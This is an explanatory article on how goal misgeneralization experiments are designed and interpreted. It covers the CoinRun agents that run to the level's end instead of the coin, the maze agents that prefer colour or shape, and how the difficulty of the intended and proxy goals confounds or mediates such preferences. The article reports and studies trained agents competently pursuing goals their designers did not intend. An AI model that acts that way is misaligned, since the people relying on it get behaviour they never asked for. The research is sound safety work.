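# Matching the difficulty of intended and proxy goals in goal misgeneralization experiments

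## Why a preference for a proxy goal is hard to interpret

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its designers did not intend. It can happen when the intended goal and another goal, called a proxy goal, earn the same reward throughout training but differ in other situations. Nothing in the training then shows which goal the designers intended. Researchers study the failure by training a system where the two goals agree, then testing it where they differ to see which one it follows. The system often follows the proxy, but this result is hard to interpret because the proxy is usually also easier to see or to learn.

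### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard example. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase a numerical reward, to train agents on a platform video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

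The reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025), so this was not goal misspecification. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe goal misspecification in the *International AI Safety Report* as giving a system an imperfect stand-in for people's actual goal.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although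 standing still would usually have scored 0 or 1. Better skills do not necessarily help with goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is skewed, improving the world model only makes the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

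Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a formal test. The test compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), assumes a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and the second, p_dev(τ), assumes a mixture of policies that optimize nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). They computed both quantities in a small grid. For a policy that walked to the goal's old location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under p_agt and 30 under p_dev (lower means a better explanation), and the test classed the policy as an agent with near certainty. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability that it was an agent was about 7 percent.

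Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it pursue that goal well. Their definition concerns only which goals the behaviour is consistent with, so the system need not represent a goal internally.

### The two-by-two design

Most experiments on this question share one layout, whether they use agents in a game or classifiers that sort text and images. (For classifiers, researchers speak of features of the input where they would speak of goals for an agent.) Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, set it out for sentence classification. Each example either has the intended feature or lacks it, and either has the proxy feature or lacks it:

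| | Proxy present | Proxy absent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended present | Both (ambiguous training) | Intended only (conflict test) |
| Intended absent | Proxy only (conflict test) | Neither (ambiguous training) |

Ambiguous training uses the cells "both" (label 1) and "neither" (label 0), so a learner that relies on either feature makes no mistakes. The conflict test uses the other two cells, where the features predict different labels. For example, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, from a 2026 project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes training a language model to separate Spanish code from English prose, then testing it on Spanish prose and English code. The model had learned to sort by language.

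In CoinRun, the training levels contain a spot with both features (the coin at the end) and many spots with neither. In the test levels the coin is away from the end, so a single level contains both conflict cases, a coin that isn't at the end and an end without a coin. The agent therefore has a choice between two destinations, but the test is an imperfect one because an agent running to the right may hit the coin by accident. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues compared their results with how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

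An experimenter needs to test a classifier in both conflict cells, where only one of the two features is present, to tell which rule it learned. Exactly four rules fit the training data: follow the intended feature, follow the proxy, require both, or accept either. "Require both" gives 0 in both conflict cells, and "accept either" gives 1 in both. If every test example had the proxy but not the intended feature, the experimenter could not tell a classifier that requires both features from one that follows the intended feature, because both would give 0.

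The same layout works with more than two features. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues built a "diagonal" training set for *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), in which colour, shape and other properties of an object vary together, so that each one alone is enough to predict the label. They scored the trained network on all combinations of these properties, including those missing from training. With L classes, a network that relies on only one property scores 100 percent when the images are labelled by that property and 1/L when they are labelled by any other.

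Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a more recent formal version for reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing, for some margin C, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short on the intended goal. Suppose a share α of training levels is distinguishing, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the best possible return. They prove that if α ≤ ε, training could settle on a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment but loses more than βC on the intended goal, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. This is possible because a policy that fails only on a share α of the training levels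 loses at most α, which is too little for training to rule it out.

The theorem shows that the failure is possible but does not predict that it will happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias, which determines which policy is learned when training leaves several open.

### Inductive bias, predictivity and availability

Inductive bias is anything in a learner, apart from the data, that makes it settle on one rule over another that fits equally well. The idea goes back to Mitchell, who defined bias in a 1980 paper, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell called the set of rules that fit the data the version space, and argued that the data alone can never select from it. In the two-by-two design, the version space contains the four rules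 listed above, and one of them, following the proxy, is wrong in both conflict cells.

The *Technical Note* on bias and the quantification of stability defines a learner as biased toward one rule over another if it prefers that rule when the data favour neither. The bias is stronger the more the data must favour the other rule before the learner switches. In CoinRun the bias was fairly weak, since placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. For cases where the data favour neither rule, *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) measures the preference as the distance from chance when the two features disagree, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, with zero meaning no preference. Shah and colleagues note that random effects, such as a network's starting weights, help decide which rule a system learns, so one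 agent's choice is weak evidence about the kind of learner it is.

A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the correct label in training. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) write it as ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and z is the feature's value. A feature's availability is how easily a learner can extract and use it, regardless of its predictivity.

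In ambiguous training, both features match the label every time, but a network isn't necessarily equally likely to use either one. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object predicted the label 90 percent of the time. The larger they made the circle relative to the square, the more the network relied on the circle. When the circle was four times as available, as measured by relative size, the network favoured it even when it was less predictive than the square. Scimeca and colleagues found a similar bias when the features were perfectly predictive. On simple drawn shapes, every type of network they tried preferred colour by a wide margin. They attribute this to colour having a shorter description than the alternatives.

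Explaining a model's preference by availability can be circular. Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than the feature's statistics would justify. If an experimenter infers availability from the model's choice, saying that the model chose the more available feature doesn't explain the choice. Hermann and colleagues avoid this in their own experiments by fixing the size of each object beforehand. When designers can't set the difficulty directly, they have to estimate it from a measurement made before the conflict test, such as codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels using a classifier that learns during transmission.

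### One result, three explanations

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent earns a reward for reaching a marked tile in a room. In every training room, the tile carries both a large red square and a small star. The designers want the agent to go to stars. The square is visible from anywhere in the room, but the star is only a few pixels wide, and furniture hides it until the last steps of each trip. For the test, the designers put the square on one tile and the star on another, and the agent goes to the square in 95 of 100 rooms.

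The agent may have preferred the proxy goal because it could not see the star. If the software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, a mark a few pixels wide may vanish, leaving only one goal visible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a similar problem when they re-examined a maze experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Shrinking the images erased one type of goal object about half the time and the other about a fifth of the time. Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on whether to include an agent that cannot see stars. Langosco and colleagues would include it because it acts with a purpose and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, because the agent is not capable of achieving the intended goal.

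Another possibility is that the agent saw the star well enough, but going to the square was easier to learn. The square shows which way to turn from the first step of every trip, while the star does so only at the end, so the agent gets far more practice steering by the square. Once it reaches the tile every time, little error remains for it to learn about stars from. Langosco and colleagues expect this in general because a proxy may be denser than the intended goal, giving the learner feedback more often.

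Another possible explanation is that the learner favours goals of the square's kind, for example goals defined by colour over goals defined by shape. It would then still choose the square if the star were just as large, just as often in view and just as quick to learn. People tend to assume this explanation, which has the widest consequences. A sharper image would fix an agent that failed to see the star, and moving the furniture might fix one that had too little practice with it. A general preference for colour would probably reappear in other tasks where a colour and a shape go together in training.

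Making the star bigger would not reveal the cause of the agent's preference. A bigger star is easier both to see and to learn from, so if the agent switched to it, either kind of difficulty could explain the switch. The change might also make the star the easier of the two goals, in which case the agent could switch to it despite a bias toward colour.

CoinRun leaves much the same uncertainty. Training succeeded when the coin was randomly placed in 2 percent of levels, which shows that these agents can detect the coin, the intended goal, and learn to pursue it. It does not show that the coin was as easy to learn as the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues write that the proxy "appears to be easier for the agent to learn", and they list simpler features and features favoured by inductive bias together as one possible reason.

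It is also unclear which proxy to compare with the coin, because "go to the end of the level" could mean moving right or going to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. An experimenter who matched the coin and the wall for difficulty would have used a proxy that the agent's behaviour did not follow.

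The two-by-two design with ambiguous training equalizes only the predictivity of the two goals. An experimenter must also hold other differences between them equal before a preference for the proxy counts as evidence that the learner favours that kind of goal.

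## Maze agents that preferred one colour or shape

### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which both goals are visible properties of a single object, whereas in CoinRun one goal is an object and the other is a place or a direction. The agent had to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so going to yellow things and going to lines earned the same reward in training. In the test, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its training goal. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line.

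These agents appear to prefer colour to shape, possibly because a pixel's values give its colour directly, while a network has to learn to combine many pixels to recognise a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered this explanation after looking at the images that the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks the image to 64 × 64, so each square in the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, is only 2 or 3 pixels across. This shrinking often erased the objects, and it erased the line more often than the gem. Objects that were still visible consisted of one to four coloured pixels. The colours also did not match exactly, because the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

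The vanishing line could explain a good part of the preference for the gem, but probably not all of it. The gem was visible in about 80 percent of the 100 levels that the researchers sampled, and the line in about 50 percent. If an agent with no preference went to whichever object it could see, and picked at random when it saw both or neither, it would choose the gem about 65 percent of the time, well short of the observed 89 percent.

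Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the experiment. They redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, with each colour channel either fully on or fully off. They used only mazes of 5 × 5 squares, with each square about 13 pixels across, and removed dead ends so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents.

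They measured capability by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. To account for objects reached by accident, they used an invisible object, as in the CoinRun experiment. An agent stepped on it about 20 percent of the time on its way to a yellow line, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

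The preference for the gem persisted after these changes. Of the first 100 agents, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red line, although several had no preference and still navigated well. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither red nor green is the colour of the training goal.

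### Detecting the goal through one colour channel

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how computers store images. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is fully on in the red and green channels and off in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel or both. All of these work equally well in training. On a black background, they lead to different situations in the test:

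| Channel the agent uses | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green only | Detects only the gem | Detects both |

An agent that uses only the green channel goes to the yellow gem because it can't detect the red line. This problem differs from the vanishing line in the original experiment. The red line is now clearly present in the image, but the agent has learned a way of detecting its goal that misses the line.

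Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mainly through colour, but their account seems to need some role for shape as well. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses only this channel can tell them apart only by shape. If such agents prefer the green line, as the researchers suppose, they are choosing the shape of their training goal.

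The channel account alone also doesn't explain why agents in the first experiments chose the green line more readily than the red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels and can make an object stand out more in one channel than in the others. When they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. Given a choice between the two, these agents split roughly evenly as a group, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

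If the account is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, since either way it has trouble detecting the red line. A regression across the agents supported this, with the first preference explaining 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), though the researchers had expected a closer relationship. One agent didn't fit the account. It preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to seek the line shape, with a weaker preference for green.

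Another result fits the account even less well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued each. They write that they cannot explain this. A yellow line looks exactly like a red line in the red channel, so an agent that had learned the shape in that channel should have chosen it. In other tests, these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80 percent of the time, which exceeds the level for a full preference. The researchers suggest that the agents may have avoided green and blue lines because they mistook them for walls. A yellow line is also bright in the green channel, so some agents may have avoided it too, which may explain the result.

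### Different seeds, different preferences

The 100 agents in each of these groups differed only in their random seed, a number that determined each network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Yet some preferred the green line and others the red line.

This is informative because the red and green channels are nearly matched. For a yellow line on a black background, they are equally predictive and equally bright. The match isn't perfect, though. Agents that preferred the red line became somewhat less capable in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent. Even with the features this closely matched, some agents had clear preferences, but the group split about evenly between the two colours. To show that a learner is biased when two features are equally difficult, an experimenter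 therefore has to show that many separately trained agents prefer the same one.

Some preferences are so rare that finding them takes very large samples. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were in single-channel colours.

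Image classifiers vary in a similar way. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested whether each copy matched new objects by shape or by colour. The copies chose shape 62.8 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, although their accuracy on ImageNet was almost identical. By contrast, Scimeca and colleagues found little variation over 10 runs in their networks' preference for colour. The amount of variation may depend on how much the features differ in difficulty. If colour is much easier than every alternative, nearly all runs will use it, but chance has more influence when two features are about equally easy.

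### Agents that preferred shape

A later maze study, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about colour and shape. Brown and Young trained agents to reach black, red or blue objects shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which could be any of the eight red or black ones, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent on all pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour (green) and two new shapes. That made 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each.

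Brown and Young first asked whether the agents' choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. They gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which the probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including others that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The choices were quite consistent, although nothing in the training required this. Consistency doesn't establish the cause of a preference, since an agent that had trouble detecting lines would also consistently choose gems over lines.

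To compare features, the researchers averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Brown and Young also fitted a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. In this model, training on a goal raises the value of other objects according to how similar they are to it. Similarity is φ′ · SSᵀφ, where φ and φ′ list the features of the training goal and the other object, and S is a matrix fitted to the choices of all the agents. The diagonal entries of SSᵀ give the strength of each feature:

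| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

These values can be used to calculate the model's predictions for a test like the one with the gem and the line. For an agent trained on a red cross, the similarity is 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.7 for a red diamond, so the agent should choose by shape. For an agent trained on a red diamond, the similarity is 3.6 for a blue diamond and 3.7 for a red cross, so the agent should be almost indifferent. Whether agents prefer colour or shape thus depends on which colour and which shape the experimenter picks. Langosco and colleagues used only one training object, a yellow line, and a line may be a weak shape, like a diamond.

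### The effect of earlier training

An agent's preferences also depended on what it had learned before. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. The cross is the strongest feature in the table, but an agent that already goes to red things has little left to learn from a red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which features that are easy to learn suppress the learning of others.

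Their model reproduces the effect. In the model, training on a goal continues until the goal's value reaches a fixed target, and each stage changes the agent in proportion to the distance remaining. If all values start at zero, training on a red diamond raises the value of a red cross to 42 percent of the target. A second stage on the red cross then has only 58 percent left to cover, so it adds less value to the cross shape.

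The order of the stages can therefore matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents were often much less likely to value the cross shape if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature. Overall, order explained only a small part of the differences between agents. The full model predicted the preferred object in 79.0 percent of pairs, and a version that ignored order predicted it in 78.6 percent. A version that used only the last stage predicted it in 71.7 percent.

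Two goals matched for difficulty in a new network may therefore not be matched in one with previous training, because two features that are equally easy at the start can become unequal once the network has learned to use one of them.

### Could the drawing of the objects explain the difference?

Brown and Young write that the stronger effect of shape agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But Langosco and colleagues and Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone can't explain why the results differ.

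The earlier findings are also weaker support than they seem. Ritter and colleagues attribute their networks' shape bias partly to the labels in ImageNet, which mostly follow shape. Hill, Clark and colleagues tested that idea in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), using agents rewarded for bumping into the object that a word named. In one condition, the agents learned eight colour words, eight shape words and a nonsense word that always referred to, for example, a black pencil. They then had to apply the nonsense word to either a blue pencil or a black fork, and they preferred the object with the matching colour. Agents showed a notable preference for shape only when they were taught 20 shape words and no colour words.

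Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, likewise produced a shape bias by training convolutional networks on labels that followed shape. When the labels followed colour, the networks developed a colour bias and needed less data to do so. They also found that the way they drew the objects could create a preference before any training. An untrained network favoured shape when they drew texture over an object's colours. They avoided this by putting texture in a separate fourth channel, and the untrained network then chose colour 42 percent of the time, shape 38 percent and texture 20 percent.

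How the mazes were drawn could have affected the results in several ways, most obviously through the size of the squares. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes is 16 pixels across, compared with 2 or 3 in the largest mazes of the original experiment, so their agents had a much better chance of learning shapes. But size probably doesn't explain why their results differ from those in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, where the squares were almost as large.

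The background is a more promising explanation. Brown and Young used black for walls and reserved grey for the agent, so the floor was presumably white. On a white floor, a red object is dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue object is dark in the red and green channels. A red cross and a blue cross therefore look the same in the green channel, and an agent that detects its goal there will carry the shape over to the new colour. On a black background, a red line and a green line have no channel in common, so the agent will not carry the shape over in this way. Brown and Young's colour scheme may therefore have made it easy to recognise a familiar shape in a new colour, while the black backgrounds of Ramanauskas and Şimşek made it hard. Training the same agents on both backgrounds would test this.

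The black walls also lower the average for colour. An agent can't find a black goal by looking for black, since most of the black in the maze is wall. Brown and Young report that agents trained on black goals generalised by shape instead. Black predicts the goal less well than shape does, so this result is weak evidence of which feature the learner favours. Without black, the average fitted strength of the training colours rises from 3.6 to 4.7. That is still below the average of 6.2 for the four training shapes, so black accounts for only part of the gap.

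The three maze studies differ in which of these influences they removed:

| Influence on the choice | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the goal | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Objects vanishing from the image | Left | Removed | Removed |
| Mismatched shades of one colour | Left | Removed | Removed |
| Background favouring some colours | Left | Largely removed by black backgrounds | Left |
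| Chance differences between seeds | Several seeds | 100 or more seeds per experiment | One seed per agent |
| Some colours or shapes being easier to learn | Left | Left | Left, but estimated from choices |

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which matters most for their simplest comparison, among the 12 agents with a single training goal. Only three of these agents trained on a cross and four on a red object. Brown and Young argue that using many similar combinations of goals serves much the same purpose as repeating seeds, which is more convincing for the model fitted to all of the agents.

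None of the three studies measured how easily an agent learns a goal defined only by colour and one defined only by shape, which would require separate control runs. Brown and Young's strengths don't measure this either, because they are derived from the same kind of choices they are meant to explain. A high value for the cross could mean that crosses are easy to detect at 16 pixels, or that the network would favour them even if every shape were equally easy to detect.

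## Whether difficulty is a confound or the bias itself

Researchers disagree about whether a difference in difficulty, like those in the maze experiments, spoils the measurement of a preference. Some consider difficulty a confound because it could produce the result by itself. In their view, experimenters cannot infer what kind of goal the learner favours unless the two goals are equally difficult. Others consider ease of learning to be the inductive bias. They argue that learners settle on one rule rather than another because it is easier to learn, so matching the goals for difficulty removes what the experimenter set out to measure.

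The same result can support either view. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks able to classify images by either a low-level or a high-level cue favoured the low-level one when both were equally present. Learning the symbols that made up the high-level cue took by far the most passes through the training data, while every other cue took fewer than 100. The study suggests that training settles on whichever solution it can reach in fewer steps. If ease is the bias, the experiment has shown both the preference for low-level cues and its cause, but if difficulty is a confound, it has not shown that networks prefer low-level cues as such.

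### The case for equalizing difficulty

Psychologists who compare animal species have argued about this since the 1960s. In 1965, Bitterman discussed fish that failed to improve at tasks in which the rewarded option keeps switching. He wrote that the fish might lack the ability, or that some "contextual variable" in the experiment, such as sensory demand, motor demand, hunger or the attractiveness of the reward, might have put them at a disadvantage.

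Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a case where such variables explained the whole difference. Pigeons had long seemed unable to learn the rule "choose the picture that matches the sample", which monkeys learn readily. But when the pigeons had to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, and trained with three pictures instead of two, they applied the rule to new pictures as well as monkeys, which needed neither change. An experimenter who tested both species under identical conditions would have mistaken a difference in how the two species treated the sample for a difference in what they could learn.

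Equalizing difficulty is clearly useful when researchers want to measure something other than ease. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* tests whether learners classify by a rule about one feature or by overall similarity to the training examples. To avoid confounds, the researchers used points in a plane, with horizontal and vertical position as the features. The two features were equivalent by design, so learners chose between them exactly at chance when they conflicted. The researchers could then attribute the remaining differences to how the learners used the features. A linear model followed a rule, a similarity-based model did not, and neural networks fell in between.

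### The case that ease is the bias

Ease of learning counts as a bias under Mitchell's broad definition, and later definitions include it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines shortcut bias as a model's inherent preference for simpler cues over complex ones. Even the study with the points in a plane defines "feature-level bias" as which feature a system learns more easily and therefore uses. The study treats ease as one bias and equalizes it only to measure another.

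Scimeca and colleagues give a reason why ease and preference might be the same thing. Many settings of a network's weights fit ambiguous training data. Those that rely on a simple cue take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that rely on a complex one, so training is much more likely to end at one of them. This can have serious consequences. For example, when ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, the networks generally preferred ethnicity. If this account is right, simplicity produces the preference rather than distorting an underlying one. Two equally simple cues would have about equally many solutions, so little preference would remain.

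How easy a goal is to learn also depends on the learner. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares networks to speakers who save effort by saying "plane" instead of "airplane". The effort saved depends on the speaker's vocal anatomy and earlier language experience, as well as the length of the word. Anatomy corresponds to a network's architecture, and language experience to its training data.

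Lovering and colleagues apply this idea to pre-trained language models. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal representation of it. Lovering and colleagues argue that probes measure the representation's inductive biases, because the more easily a probe can extract a feature, the less evidence the model needs in further training before it adopts that feature. They say they have not shown that extractability causes the model's choice of feature. To test this, they suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model chooses a different feature.

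Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that measuring inductive bias should be the whole purpose of probing. They treat a representation R and a probe P as a single model and score it by its Bayesian evidence, the probability that the model gives to the correct labels π for the texts τ before it has learned from them:

p(π | τ, R, P) = ∫ p(π | f) p(f | R(τ), P) df

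Here f stands for the probe's outputs, and the integral averages over all the outputs the probe could produce, weighted by how likely they are in advance. A probe gives the correct labels a low probability if it is too simple to produce them, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labellings. The inductive bias of a representation for a task is the highest evidence that any probe achieves with it. Immer and colleagues note that for a probabilistic model, this is equivalent to measuring codelength, since less probable labels take more bits to transmit.

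On this definition, a representation is biased toward a feature exactly when the feature is easy to extract from it. Immer and colleagues applied the measure to 28 language tasks. Pre-trained representations always scored at least as high as random ones, which had not been true with other ways of probing. The ranking of the pre-trained representations depended on the task. For example, fastText had a better inductive bias than the language model BERT on all the single-word tasks in Turkish. fastText builds word vectors from fragments of words and ignores context, and Turkish forms words by adding many endings.

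Immer and colleagues' argument establishes less about goal misgeneralization than the shared term "inductive bias" suggests. They measure how well a representation suits one set of labels. In ambiguous training, the intended feature and the proxy give the same labels, so the evidence is a single number that does not show which feature the probe used. They present it as an advantage that their method does not assume which features are spurious. To compare the two features, an experimenter has to label separate data by each one, as Lovering and colleagues did, which gives a difficulty for each feature. Finding out whether a model relies on the easier feature when the two conflict still requires a conflict test.

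### The parts of a goal's difficulty

Part of the disagreement arises because "difficulty" covers several things, especially for an agent that has to act:

| Part of the difficulty | Example | Included in codelength? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the object | Shrinking the image can erase a thin line | Yes, if measured on the agent's own images |
| Computing the rule | A pixel gives colour directly, but shape requires combining many pixels | Yes |
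| Learning to reach it | The only route may lead through another object | No |
| How often reward arrives | A wandering agent often reaches a nearby goal and rarely a distant one | No |

Codelength is measured with a classifier that labels inputs, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of finding a route or waiting for a reward. Two goals with equal codelengths can therefore still differ in how hard they are for an agent to learn. The maze experiments partly avoided this problem because colour and shape belonged to the same object in training, so both goals had the same route and reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent can practise moving right at every step, whether or not it is near the coin.

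Three of these parts resemble variables on Bitterman's list. Detection is a sensory demand, reaching the goal is a motor demand, and the frequency of reward is close to the attractiveness of reward. Computing the rule has no counterpart on the list because it is part of the ability the psychologist wants to study.

This suggests treating the parts differently. If the image no longer contains the line, no learner could find it, so an agent's failure to find it is not evidence about its bias. How hard a shape is to recognise depends on the network, so it is much more reasonable to count that difficulty as bias. Colombo and Scarf make a similar distinction. They accept the objection that an apparatus prevented an animal from properly processing a stimulus, but think few people would attribute a difference in ability to a change in the size of the stimuli.

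### Confounders and mediators

Statisticians distinguish a confounder, which influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, from a mediator, through which the cause produces its effect. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that reversing one arrow in a causal diagram turns a confounder into a mediator without changing any of the correlations. Researchers use the same statistical test in both cases. They therefore cannot tell from data on difficulty and choices alone whether difficulty is a confound, because that depends on where the difficulty came from.

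In the hypothetical room with the red square and the small star, the designers could have drawn the star larger, so its difficulty was a confounder. But if shape is harder than colour for a network, the goal is hard because it is a shape. Difficulty is then a mediator, through which the kind of goal affects the network's choice.

Holding a mediator fixed measures a different effect from letting it vary. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. Its total effect includes both influences, so it depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant. Its direct effect, with pregnancy held fixed, is a stable biological relationship that carries over between populations. Both effects are real, and a doctor might need to know either one.

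### Total preference, sensitivity and residual preference

The same distinction applies to a learner's choice between two goals. A simple model of the choice is

log-odds of following the proxy = a + b · ln(MDL(t) / MDL(s)).

The log-odds of a choice with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50 percent. MDL(t) and MDL(s) are the minimum description lengths, or codelengths, of the intended feature and the proxy, so the ratio MDL(t)/MDL(s) is above 1 when the proxy is easier. The left side is the total preference, which the experimenter observes without adjusting the difficulty of either goal. The sensitivity b is how strongly the choice responds to relative difficulty. The residual preference a is what remains when the codelengths are equal, since ln(1) = 0. The straight-line form is an assumption made for convenience.

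Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 0.4, b = 1, and the intended feature has five times the codelength of the proxy. The log-odds are 0.4 + ln(5) = 2.01, so the learner follows the proxy about 88 percent of the time. With equal codelengths, the log-odds are 0.4 and the learner follows the proxy 60 percent of the time. The difference in difficulty therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the preference for the proxy.

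Other learners could also choose the proxy 88 percent of the time when the ratio is 5:

| Invented learner | Ratio 5 (proxy easier) | Ratio 1 (matched) | Ratio 1/5 (intended easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, b = 1 | 88% | 60% | 23% |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| a = 0, b = 1.25 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

An ordinary conflict test gives only the ratio 5 column, where all three learners look the same. Testing one matched pair reveals a but not b. To estimate both, an experimenter has to test the learner at several levels of relative difficulty. Comparative psychologists call this systematic variation, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* describes as varying in turn each factor that might explain a difference between two groups, such as motivation, and seeing whether the difference persists.

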